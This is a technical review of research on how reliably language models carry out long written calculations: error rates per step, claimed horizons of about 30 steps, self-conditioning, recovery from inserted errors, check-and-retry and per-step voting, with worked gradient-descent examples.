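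The prompt broke a single transition into seven small steps. The model explained each one, wrote out the whole new tape and waited for the word "continue". A program checked the tape after every transition and ended the run at the first mistake. This setup is close to ideal for a written recurrence, since the user spells out the rule and the model writes down the complete state every time.

Lima and colleagues define accuracy at transition i as the share of runs in which the model got at least the first i transitions right, counting only runs on machines that last at least i transitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four models, was below 25% from transition 60 onwards. If the error rate is constant, a model that gets 97.7% of individual transitions right will complete 60 transitions without a mistake in a quarter of runs. The paper's introduction therefore greatly understates the model's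 accuracy on individual transitions when it says the model gets a transition right only about a quarter of the time.

Half of the runs kept the full conversation in the prompt. In the other half, each request contained only the instructions, the rules and the current tape. In those runs, transition 60 was the same kind of task as transition 1, because the prompt's length changed only with the tape and it contained no earlier mistakes. Accuracy still fell, because each additional transition was another chance to make a mistake. The runs with the full conversation did better overall. Lima and colleagues suggest that the earlier worked transitions helped the model get the next one right.

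Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, both with the full conversation, completed a machine of 128 transitions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini, the oldest of the four models, both did better on long runs than the newer GPT-5.4. This probably reflects settings more than ability. The experimenters left all settings except randomness at their defaults, and in the runs without history Gemini wrote about 38,000 tokens per machine, against 5,000 for GPT-5.4 and 3,000 for GPT-5.2. The Gemini runs with full history cost $1.71 each on average, while a short Python program does the same calculation almost instantly.

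### Losing the place in the instructions

A model writing out a recurrence can make a mistake either in applying the rule or in finding the next input in the prompt. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) tests these separately. A Code World Model (CWM) is a language model trained on records of Python programs as they run. It alternates between writing a line of the program and writing the values of all the variables.

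Rahmani gave CWM programs of 8 to 128 lines, in which every line reorders the values of five variables. Without help, the model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines. Most failures began when the model copied the next line of the program incorrectly, which made all later results wrong even if it applied each reordering correctly.

Rahmani then inserted the correct line at each step, so that the model only had to update the values. The final values were now right in 90% of the 128-line programs, which corresponds to less than one mistake in 1,000 updates. Rahmani reports correct tracking over "hundreds of steps", though the longest program tested had 128 lines.

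So this model was good at applying the rule but much worse at keeping track of which line it was on. The lines of these programs are unnumbered and look very similar, which must make it easy to jump to the wrong one. GPT-5 also did worse on these programs as they got longer.

Accuracy also depends on the type of data. When Rahmani nested five simple functions, the CWM made no mistakes in 70 tests on data other than text strings, such as numbers and lists. On strings, it was right 75% of the time with two functions and 25% with five. Its accuracy on single string functions was 95.3%, which would give 79% over five if the errors were independent. Rahmani attributes the errors to the way a small change to a string can alter how the whole string splits into tokens. For example, the separator "-." is one token on its own but merges into other tokens inside a longer string, so the model fails to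 find it.

### Is there a ceiling at about 30 steps?

The results so far are compatible with models making mistakes at some rate, and with better models or better conditions lowering that rate. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make the stronger claim in *The Deterministic Horizon* that the design of transformers limits exact state tracking to a few dozen steps, and that more reasoning or training won't help much.

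The main task gives the model a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and a target order. The model has to reach the target by swapping neighbouring items, writing out the order after every swap. A problem's difficulty is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. For twelve models, the difficulty at which accuracy fell to 50% ranged from 19 swaps (Qwen-2.5-7B) to 31 (o3-mini).

Guo and colleagues fit these results with an error rate that rises as the calculation gets longer. For GPT-4o, the error rate at step d is 0.02 + 0.001d, and the chance of completing d steps without a mistake is then at most about

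exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

This gives an accuracy of 78% at 10 steps, 50% at 22 and 35% at 30. GPT-4o's measured accuracy was 78% at 10 steps and 34% at 30. Close agreement is partly expected because the two constants come from the same data, but a rising error rate still fits better than a constant one.

The evidence for a ceiling is that several attempts to raise accuracy raised it only slightly. Telling the models exactly how many swaps they needed added 3.6 to 6.9 percentage points. Encouraging them to reason for longer added about one point. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the ideal length added 0.9 points on problems that needed more than 20 swaps.

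Guo and colleagues propose that attention spreads over more positions as the text grows, which makes the current state harder to pick out. Raw capacity isn't the limit, since by their estimate one attention layer in a large model could pass on about 18,000 bits, and representing the order of 16 items takes only 44. But the spreading they measured accounts for about 11% of the rise in errors that their formula requires. The rest would have to come from a loss of attention to the important tokens, which they did not measure.

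The task may not measure state tracking alone, because the model has to find the swaps as well as carry them out. Of the failures that Guo and colleagues analysed, 21% were cases of stopping too early and 11% of going round in circles, and these look more like problems with the search. The deeper problems also use longer lists, so the size of the state grows with depth, much as number size grew with length in the arithmetic procedures. But Guo and colleagues report horizons in the same range for tasks that involve no search, such as following a given table of transitions, so search can't be the whole explanation.

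The fine-tuning result is the weakest part of the argument because it comes from one small model and a modest amount of data. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained an even smaller model (4 billion parameters) on a much larger dataset of written searches. Each problem gives a stock of resources, rules for converting one resource into another, and a goal. The model writes down every stock it can reach and marks it as new or already visited, so it must keep track of those it has found. A program checks each line.

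After 100 million tokens of training, the model confused new and visited stocks 184.5 times in every 10,000 opportunities. After 600 million tokens, the rate had fallen to 0.66 in every 10,000. By then, 99.2% of its solutions were completely correct, including every line of the search, and the searches on these problems averaged about 100 lines. This shows that a transformer can track a state exactly beyond about 31 steps. However, the model was trained heavily on a single narrow task, so the result doesn't indicate how a general assistant will perform.

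Ordinary models without such training have also gone well past 31 steps. GPT-5 did so with running totals, although a sum can be split into groups. The CWM kept five variables correct for 128 lines when it had the right commands.

Panda and colleagues report further evidence from the easiest settings in their benchmark, with decimals between 0 and 1 and a look-back of one. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote out its steps in all 2,000 of these problems and got every step right in 99.3% of them. A tenth of the problems were 95 lines long. Even if all the faulty runs were among those, more than nine in ten of the 95-line runs would have had no mistakes.

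The range of 19 to 31 steps is therefore best read as a measurement of twelve particular models on particular tasks. In Guo and colleagues' data, the number of steps rises with model size, from 19 or 20 for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to 28 for those with about 70 billion. Error rates may well rise with length in most current models, but that wouldn't amount to a fixed limit, because training can lower the error rate at every length.

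### Unaided and tool-assisted results

Guo and colleagues also let the models call a program that solves the swap problem. On problems that needed more than 20 swaps, the twelve models scored 17% to 42% without the program and 76% to 94% with it. The program helped at every depth, and GPT-4o's accuracy with it fell only from 94% to 82% between the shallowest and deepest problems.

The program in this test solves the whole problem. The model gives it the starting order and the target, then reports the full list of swaps it returns. The gap of more than 50 points is therefore the most a tool could add, since users rarely have a perfect solver for their exact problem. A model that has to write its own program can make mistakes in it. Tong and colleagues found a smaller gain, about 32 points, when models wrote the code themselves.

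Even with a perfect solver, models got between 6% and 24% of the answers wrong. Guo and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in formatting the request, reading the result and copying it out. Small models made more of these mistakes, with Qwen-2.5-7B scoring 76% and o3-mini 94%. A model that uses a tool still has to copy a long result correctly.

For short problems the difference may not be worth the trouble. Unaided accuracy was above 85% when ten swaps or fewer were enough.

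### Why the results are so far apart

To put the results on one scale, the last column of the table gives the error rate per step that would produce each result if the rate were constant. The rate often varies, so these figures are averages for comparison only.

| Study | Calculation | Model | Runs that succeeded | Error rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Running total, no working | Qwen3-32B | Under 50% within 15 steps | At least 4.5% |
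| Guo and colleagues | Finding a series of swaps | GPT-4o | 50% at 22 steps | 3.1% |
| Lima and colleagues | Turing machine | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Under 25% at 60 steps | At least 2.3% |
| Rahmani | Reordering five variables, commands supplied | CWM | 90% at 128 steps | 0.08% |
| Sinha and colleagues | Running total, with reasoning | GPT-5 | At least 80% at 2,176 steps | 0.01% |
| Li, Song and colleagues | Written search | Trained 4B model | 99.2% at about 100 steps | 0.008% |

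The error rates differ by a factor of more than 500. When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an error rate of 3% gives a horizon of 23 steps and one of 0.01% gives nearly 7,000. There is therefore no single answer to how many steps language models can do.

Error rates depend heavily on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appears in two of the experiments, kept a running total over 120 words with 80% success, an error rate of about 0.2% per word. Its error rate on the Turing machines was about twelve times as high. Each Turing machine transition involves several lookups and a fresh copy of a tape that may have 64 symbols, while each step of the running total involves one lookup and one addition. The model matters just as much as the task. GPT-5's error rate on the same running totals was about one-eighteenth of Gemini's.

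How often the model writes the state also differs, but writing it at every step isn't enough. Qwen3-32B wrote the running total after each word and still failed within 15 steps, because it had nowhere to write the value it had looked up. The CWM wrote out all of its variables after every line, and the updates were rarely the problem on the five-variable programs. So a model seems to need room to write the intermediate results within each step as well as the state at the end.

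Written calculations use up tokens, so a tight token cap could make a horizon look shorter than it is. On a standard set of short Python functions, the CWM reached its 8,000-token limit in 4.1% of cases, nearly as often as it gave a wrong answer (4.5%). Guo and colleagues capped visible output at about the same level, while Sinha and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens. The cap probably had little effect in the swap experiments, where only 12 of 2,880 sampled outputs ended because of the cap or a timeout.

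The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, from March and April 2026. None of the experiments tested GPT-6 Astra, which does much better than earlier models without written working, so its written calculations have probably improved too. The differences between conditions, such as whether a model has room for working or has the right instruction available, are likely to last longer than the absolute numbers.

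### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles but failed on large ones, sometimes even when the prompt contained the full solution procedure. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence that the models' apparent thinking was partly an illusion.

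Sinha and colleagues reply that the models followed the correct procedure for many moves before going wrong, so their plan was correct and the mistake was in carrying it out. This is plausible because even rare errors add up over a long solution. A Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs. A model that got 99.9% of its moves right would solve the ten-disc puzzle without a mistake only 36% of the time. With twelve discs and 4,095 moves, it would succeed less than 2% of the time. Its success rate would collapse suddenly as discs were added, even though it understood the puzzle just as well as before.

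This doesn't prove that execution was the only problem. In a follow-up study, Varela and colleagues (2025) found that results on such puzzles depend heavily on how experimenters set up the task. Panda and colleagues add that a larger puzzle has both a longer solution and a larger state, so a collapse in accuracy at some size could come from either. For that reason, their own procedures vary length and look-back separately.

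## How errors grow, fade or get corrected

Suppose a model gets each step of a recurrence wrong with probability e, whatever happened at the other steps. It gets one step right with probability 1 − e, two in a row with probability (1 − e)², and a whole run of N steps with probability

(1 − e)^N

The target success rate for a job determines the highest error rate per step, e, that the job can tolerate. For a 99% chance of getting all 1,000 steps right, (1 − e)^1000 must equal 0.99. This gives e = 1 − 0.99^(1/1000), which is about 0.00001, or one mistake in 100,000 steps.

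A 50% horizon can therefore mislead readers about how far to trust a model. At any constant error rate, a model can do about 69 times as many steps with 50% success as with 99% success. At GPT-5's estimated error rate on running totals, the 50% horizon is nearly 7,000 words but the 99% horizon is only about 100. Sinha and colleagues point out that the horizon grows very quickly as step accuracy approaches 100%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the 50% horizon ten times as long.

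The formula holds only if the error rate stays the same throughout, mistakes are independent, the model never corrects them, and any mistake spoils the answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it only as a baseline, since a run can still succeed if the model corrects its mistakes, and dependence between mistakes can raise or lower the success rate. For example, if a model makes no mistakes in half of its runs and has a 2% error rate in the other half, its average error rate is 1%. It completes 100 steps without a mistake 57% of the time, compared with 37% if every run had an error rate of 1%.

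### Self-conditioning: mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In the running-total test with one word per message, step accuracy fell as the conversation went on. Step accuracy doesn't count earlier mistakes in the total, so the model was getting worse at individual steps.

Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations, the growing length of the text and the model's own mistakes in it. To separate them, they replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at the 100th message. When all the earlier replies were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect. Smaller models had become less accurate, so length alone lowers their accuracy somewhat. Accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong replies rose, even in the largest models.

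They call this effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to continue text in the most likely way, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one. The same tendency lets a model learn from correct examples in its prompt, which may be why larger models still have the problem.

Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models kept about the same accuracy at message 100 even when every earlier reply was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or they may have done better because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the prompt. Ordinary models improved when the experimenters deleted the earlier conversation, but that requires a program outside the model. Asking them to check their answers solved only part of the problem.

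The result for reasoning models may not apply to long unaided calculations. The wrong values were in earlier replies, and the model could reason afresh about each new message. In a long calculation, a mistake would be in the chain of thought that the model is still writing.

### Declines faster than the formula predicts

If the error rate per step is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a model that succeeds 95% of the time at 50 steps should succeed about 90% of the time at 100. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, with all tools disabled. The tasks were replacing each letter in a string with the next letter of a shortened alphabet, adding two long numbers, and multiplying strings of Pauli operators, which are small matrices from quantum mechanics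 with a simple multiplication table.

The constant-rate formula failed on all 19 combinations of model and task that they examined. Accuracy was nearly perfect for short problems and then collapsed, at a typical length that ranged from 7 to 344 steps. They describe the decline with

success rate = exp(−b N a^(N−1))

where b is the error rate for very short problems and a sets how quickly the rate rises with length. The fitted values of a lay between 1.003 and 1.10. With b = 0.0001 and a = 1.05, for instance, the success rate is 95% at 50 steps, 29% at 100 and practically zero at 150.

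Three other curves fitted about as well, including one of the form Guo and colleagues used for GPT-4o, in which the error rate rises steadily. The data therefore show that accuracy falls faster than exponentially, but they don't determine the exact formula. Extrapolating from short tests is risky because a model with an excellent score at 50 steps could be useless at 150.

Each letter in the letter task can be replaced without looking at the others, so the task isn't a recurrence, and a wrong letter can't make the next one wrong through the rule itself. The collapse must be related to how models handle long outputs. Hou and colleagues suggest that mistakes at different positions influence one another through attention, but they don't settle on a mechanism. The prompts may also have contributed. Each contained ten problems, so at a length of 100 the model had to write 1,000 letters in one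 reply, which gave it many chances to lose its place.

### Which part of a step fails

An overall error rate can hide large differences between the parts of a step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave 400 ledger records, one at a time, to Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off. For each record the model had to write how many records it had seen so far, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

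In 20 runs, the counter was right at all 8,000 steps. The error rate for copying and adding stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse, with errors rising from 0.2% to 1.1% per step after step 200. The model was still just as good at spotting codes from 5 or 40 records earlier. The additional errors were missed repeats from at least 150 records back, which could only occur late in the run, and new codes mistaken for repeats. So a rising error rate doesn't necessarily mean the model is getting worse at everything.

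The counter was also sensitive to irrelevant text. When Serval put a block of it before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs, while copying and adding showed no clear change. A list of the codes already seen reduced mistakes on duplicates but also made the counter fail in every run. Extra context that helps with one part of a calculation can therefore damage the state.

In another test, Serval raised the counter by 10 in one of the model's past replies. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number without correcting it. When each later message included a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs were right again within two steps. A single reminder was much less reliable in runs where irrelevant text kept disturbing the counter. Of 15 such runs, four stayed correct to the end and five never recovered. The reminders came from a program that had the right answer, so the model did not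 correct the errors on its own.

### A wrong step and a wrong answer

After Serval changed the counter, the model went on adding 1 correctly, so the error stayed at 10. Even if the model makes no further mistakes, the size of an error at later steps depends on the recurrence's rule.

A running total behaves like the counter, so a mistake of 10 at any step leaves the final total wrong by 10. The rule x → 3x + 5 mod 17 triples the error at each step, modulo 17. An error of 1 becomes 3, then 9, then 10, and it can't reach zero unless another mistake cancels it. Swapping cards also preserves mistakes, because two different orders remain different after the same swap. The rule x → 2x mod 16 removes every error within four steps, because doubling an error four times multiplies it by 16. Dividing and dropping the remainder can remove a mistake immediately, because 17 and 18 both give 3 when divided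 by 5.

Gradient descent can gradually remove errors. Take a model with one parameter w and a quadratic loss, (c/2)(w − m)², whose minimum is at m. The curvature c measures how fast the slope changes. The gradient is c(w − m), so with learning rate r each step is

new w = w − rc(w − m)

If a slip changes w by d, the difference after one correct step is (1 − rc)d. With rc = 0.1, each step leaves 90% of the error, so about 12% remains after 20 steps. A slip of 0.5 would shrink to about 0.06, but a grader who checks every line would mark all 20 later values wrong.

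The error shrinks only when rc is between 0 and 2. With a learning rate that makes rc = 2.5, each step multiplies the error by −1.5, and after 20 steps it is more than 3,000 times its original size. With several parameters, errors fade at different speeds in different directions. In a nearly flat direction with rc = 0.001, 98% of the error remains after 20 steps.

A mistake that recurs at every step changes where the parameter settles. Suppose the model's gradient is always too large by g. The parameter stops moving when c(w − m) + g = 0, so it settles at m − g/c. With c = 2 and g = 0.1, it ends up 0.05 too low, and neither more steps nor a smaller learning rate will fix this. In linear regression, miscopying a target value at the start produces this kind of constant error. The parameters still settle smoothly, so convergence doesn't prove that the gradients were right.

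Rounding at every step falls between these cases. If a model keeps three decimal places, each rounding error is at most 0.0005. With rc = 0.1, the accumulated effect can't exceed 0.0005 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which is 0.005. This can matter near the minimum, where rounding may cancel the update and leave the parameter stuck slightly short of it.

### When small errors take over

The rule x → 4x(1 − x), applied to a number between 0 and 1, is a standard example of chaos. On average, it roughly doubles a small error at each step. Thirteen doublings turn an error of 0.0001 into 0.82, which is nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. The table shows what happens to two starting values that differ by 0.0001 when every step is calculated correctly.

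| Step | Starting from 0.3000 | Starting from 0.3001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 | 0.0005 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 | 0.028 |
| 12 | 0.554 | 0.147 | 0.41 |
| 13 | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.49 |

A model that rounds to four decimal places will therefore soon give meaningless values even if its arithmetic is otherwise perfect. Each extra digit keeps the values roughly right for only about 3.3 more steps. Getting 100 steps roughly right would take more than 30 digits, and ordinary computer arithmetic, with about 16, strays from the true values after around 50 steps. A fair test of a language model on such a rule has to specify the rounding, or it will penalize differences that don't reflect the model's ability to follow instructions.

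*Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the steps a language model writes. It uses the Jacobian, a table showing how strongly each number in a step's output depends on each number in an earlier output. The Jacobian's spectral norm is the largest factor by which a small error can be multiplied between those two outputs. In the one-parameter example above, this factor is the size of 1 − rc.

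A model can read any earlier step, so an error can reach the end by many routes. Li, Duan and colleagues multiply the factors that scale the error along each route, then add up the routes to get an upper limit on the final error. For small transformers trained to write out gradient-descent steps for linear regression, they prove that the factor from one step to the next approaches I − (η/n)XXᵀ, the many-parameter version of 1 − rc. Here X holds the inputs of the n training examples, η is the learning rate and I is the identity matrix. If the norm of I − (η/n)XXᵀ is below 1, the total error stays bounded however long the run is.

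In ordinary language models fine-tuned on graph problems, the errors and the calculated limit both grew rapidly over the first six steps. But the limit is loose. It was about 8 times the actual gap in loss for a Qwen model, and between 100,000 and a million times the gap for Llama and Gemma models. It may be useful for comparing training methods, but not for predicting how many steps a particular model will manage.

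They also trained models in ways that reduce the amplification, partly by having the models write fewer steps. Accuracy rose by 3.5% on average, and by 8.2% on inputs 10% longer than those in training. When steps are skipped, each remaining step covers more work and is more likely to be wrong. On graph problems 20% longer than those in training, every method scored below 25%.

The mathematics treats a model's output as continuous, but written digits are discrete. A disturbance inside the network that is too small to change the chosen token disappears as soon as the model writes that token. But once the model writes a wrong digit, later steps calculate with the full error.

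### Recovery from mistakes in the working

A wrong running total looks just like a right one, so a model can find the mistake only by repeating the step from the previous total and the input, or by working out the answer another way. Errors in word problems are easier to catch because a wrong intermediate value is often inconsistent with the original question.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each model begin solving school-level word problems from the GSM8K test. Another model then changed the working, for example by turning 1.5 into 15, and the original model continued from there.

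| Model | Correct without interference | Correct after an inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |

R1 and QwQ are reasoning models, so their lead suggests that training for long reasoning also teaches models to correct errors. Later results also suggest this. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine reasoning models on 600 competition problems that all nine could solve. They inserted wrong steps, false mathematical facts, random characters and unrelated text at five points in the working. In most cases, the models reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts on nearly every problem. The smallest model did worst, and early insertions did more damage than late ones.

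The models often reacted with expressions of doubt such as "Wait". When von Recum and colleagues had the working paraphrased, which kept the content but removed many such expressions, the models wrote less and made more mistakes. Correction also takes space, and for most of the models a wrong step made the remaining working about 10% to 30% longer.

Models have also become better at spotting mistakes. When tested on finding the first wrong step in a piece of reasoning, GPT-4 was right 62% of the time for tracking shuffled objects and 44% for multi-step arithmetic. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 92% and 91%.

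*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) likewise found that inserted mathematical errors reduced accuracy by 56% for the small model Gemma 3 4B but only 7% for GPT-5.2. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reported less favourable results. Models could recognise unhelpful thoughts when asked about them but struggled to recover when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning.

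Errors in recurrences are probably harder to repair than errors in these problems. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step of a correct solution and had Gemma-2-9B continue from there. On GSM8K word problems, 3.9% of the continuations followed the error to a wrong answer, compared with 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic with a changed number. Misleading sentences did less harm on similar computational tasks, where 19% to 24% of continuations went wrong. A wrong number in the middle of a calculation is hard to notice because it doesn't look odd.

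The same difficulty appears when a model predicts how a situation described in text will change over many steps. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a made-up fact persisted when each predicted state was used as input for the next prediction. Its effect faded when the model reasoned through the changes without feeding predicted states back in. A recurrence normally has to use the previous state, unless the model returns to an earlier one and recalculates.

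### Natural mistakes are harder to fix

Tests that insert errors may overstate how well models recover from mistakes. Silver and colleagues warn that a model may detect an error added by another model more easily than one it would make itself. Von Recum and colleagues, like Jia and Mu, used only problems that the models had already solved, so a model that detected the error was able to continue correctly. Natural mistakes are more common on problems that the model has trouble solving.

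*ReflectPO* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B recovered from its own mistakes in long tasks with tools. The model recovered from 18.7% of its wrong steps, and in 14.2% of the runs with mistakes it fixed all of them. These rates are far below those for inserted errors in strong reasoning models, but Qwen3-8B is small and the tasks were not unaided calculations. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary ones on some tasks that reward step-by-step work, but they reached the right answer on only 23% of visual puzzles after a detected failure.

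Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models on inserted mistakes to teach them correction, but found no significant improvement on simple tasks. Even when a model detected its own error, it often repeated it. Training on artificial errors carried over poorly to the model's real ones, which may explain why reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, has worked better.

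How often a model corrects its errors can matter as much as how often it makes them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. If a clean run has a 1% chance of an error at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently, half the runs will have failed after about 90 steps without correction. If the model also has a 45% chance per step of repairing a contaminated run, it takes about 700 steps for half the runs to fail, nearly eight times as many, even though the error rate is the same.

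### When intermediate results are safe to reuse

Long calculations often fail near the end, and starting again wastes the correct work already done. Checking each result, keeping it if it passes and retrying only the failed step would take less computation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, work out when this is safe.

What matters is the share of accepted results that are wrong. To guarantee a success rate of 1 − δ over N steps, that share must be below

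1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N)

The requirement from the start of the section applies here to accepted results instead of steps. For 99% success over 1,000 steps, at most about one accepted result in 100,000 can be wrong. The calculation could tolerate more errors if later steps can repair them.

Suppose a model gets 90% of its steps right, and a check passes every right result but also 1% of the wrong ones. About one in 900 accepted results is then wrong, down from one in ten without the check, but that is still 100 times too many for the 1,000-step task. To meet the target, the check could pass only about one in 11,000 wrong results.

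More retries make it likelier that some result will pass, but with the same model and the same check, the share of wrong results among those that pass stays the same. Reducing that share requires a better check or a more accurate model. The experiments by Liu, Wang and colleagues used pairs of unrelated mathematics problems and repeated attempts at whole arithmetic questions, so they did not test these guarantees on long chains of dependent steps.

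The arithmetic results show how much the value of retrying can vary. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 8% of three-digit base-7 additions right on the first attempt, but produced the right answer at least once in 32 attempts for 98% of them. It never correctly multiplied base-7 numbers of seven or more digits, even with 32 attempts at each problem. Retrying helps only if one of the attempts is correct and something can recognise which one.

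### Voting on every step

A vote can replace the check if a model usually gets a step right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies voting to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, sends a model a separate request for each move. The request contains the solution strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position.

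The system collects replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Each additional vote in the required lead makes a wrong result far less likely. The table applies the formula to the whole 20-disc puzzle.

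| Lead required (k) | Success with 0.1% of replies wrong | Success with 1% of replies wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 35% | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 98.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain feasible. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without special training for reasoning, and the system completed all the moves without an error.

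The formula also assumes that attempts fail independently. If the model makes the same mistake on a position every time, more votes may just confirm the wrong answer. In two runs over 10,000 sampled moves, no move was wrong both times, which is encouraging, but in the full puzzle one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded badly formatted replies and any over 750 tokens, because long replies were wrong about 10% of the time and tended to produce repeated mistakes on the same move.

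Majority voting works best on single steps. With a 1% error rate per step, a reply that covers 500 steps has no errors only 0.7% of the time, so a vote over whole replies may never include two correct ones. This may be why Sinha and colleagues saw only marginal gains from majority voting on running totals when the model handled many words in one reply.

The model calls in MAKER used no calculator or code interpreter, so each move came from reasoning in text. But the million-move run as a whole did not rely on reasoning alone. Ordinary software split up the task, rejected suspicious replies, counted the votes and passed the chosen position to the next call. It also kept each prompt short and free of old mistakes. The check-and-retry method needs similar software if something outside the model decides which results to keep.

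A model working alone could imitate the vote by calculating each step several times in its chain of thought. But the attempts would not be independent, because the model could see the earlier ones while writing the later ones. The tendency to repeat a mistake, which Wu and colleagues observed, would make the attempts agree more often than independent ones would.

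## One gradient step worked through, and the arithmetic it needs

A gradient step has only a few stages, so a mistake has little chance to compound. But mistakes can occur in many places, and a wrong update can look as plausible as a correct one. Two examples small enough to check by hand illustrate this.

### A straight line and two points

A model predicts y as wx + b and is trained on two data points, (1, 3) and (2, 5). Training starts at w = 1 and b = 0, with a learning rate of 0.1. The loss is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between prediction and target.

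The predictions are 1 and 2, so the errors (prediction minus target) are −2 and −3, and the loss is (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5. The gradient for w is 2/n times the sum of the errors, each multiplied by its x, and the gradient for b is 2/n times the sum of the errors, where n is the number of data points (here 2, so 2/n is 1).

gradient for w = (−2 × 1) + (−3 × 2) = −8

gradient for b = −2 − 3 = −5

new w = 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8

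new b = 0 − 0.1 × (−5) = 0.5

The new predictions are 2.3 and 4.1, and the loss falls to (0.49 + 0.81)/2 = 0.65. The line y = 2x + 1 fits both points exactly, so both parameters have moved in the right direction.

Each further step, computed exactly, adds a decimal place in this example. The second step gives w = 2.05 and b = 0.66, and the third gives w = 2.127 and b = 0.713. If the inputs had two decimal places and the learning rate were 0.01, each step could add six. A model doing several steps must either round or multiply longer and longer numbers.

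### Two weights and the chain rule

In a network with more than one layer, the gradient for an early weight depends on the weights after it. The smallest example predicts y as w2 × tanh(w1 × x), where tanh is an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. Let x = 1, y = 1, w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 1, with a learning rate of 0.5. The loss this time is half the squared error. *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (Alasmary, 2026) explains that the half only cancels the 2 from differentiating the square and doesn't move the minimum.

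The first layer outputs h = tanh(0.5) = 0.4621. Since w2 is 1, the prediction is also 0.4621, the error is −0.5379 and the loss is 0.1447.

The chain rule multiplies the rates of change along the path from a weight to the loss. The path from w1 is longer than the path from w2 because it also goes through tanh and w2. The slope of tanh at this point is 1 − h² = 0.7864.

gradient for w2 = error × h = −0.5379 × 0.4621 = −0.2486

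gradient for w1 = error × w2 × (1 − h²) × x = −0.5379 × 1 × 0.7864 × 1 = −0.4230

The new values are w1 = 0.7115 and w2 = 1.1243, and the loss falls to 0.0488.

Both gradients have to use the old weights. Suppose a model updates w2 first and then uses the new value, 1.1243, in the formula for w1. It gets a gradient of −0.4756, so w1 becomes 0.7378 and the loss 0.0433, which is lower than after the correct step. If it leaves out the slope of tanh, w1 becomes 0.7689 and the loss is lower still, at 0.0374. Both mistakes make the change in w1 too large, which lowers the loss here because the correct step stops well short of the minimum.

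A falling loss therefore doesn't show that the update is correct. A better check is to estimate the gradient by changing one weight slightly in each direction. With w1 at 0.51 and 0.49, the losses are 0.14048 and 0.14894. Their difference divided by 0.02 is −0.423, which agrees with the correct gradient and rules out −0.476. However, this check needs two more evaluations of tanh, accurate to about five digits, because most of the leading digits cancel in the subtraction.

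### Where a written step can go wrong

The table shows what several mistakes would do to the straight-line example. The loss in the last column uses the real data.

| Mistake | New w | New b | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Wrong formula: factor x left out of the gradient for w | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.63 |
| Wrong sign: gradient added instead of subtracted | 0.2 | −0.5 | 18.45 |
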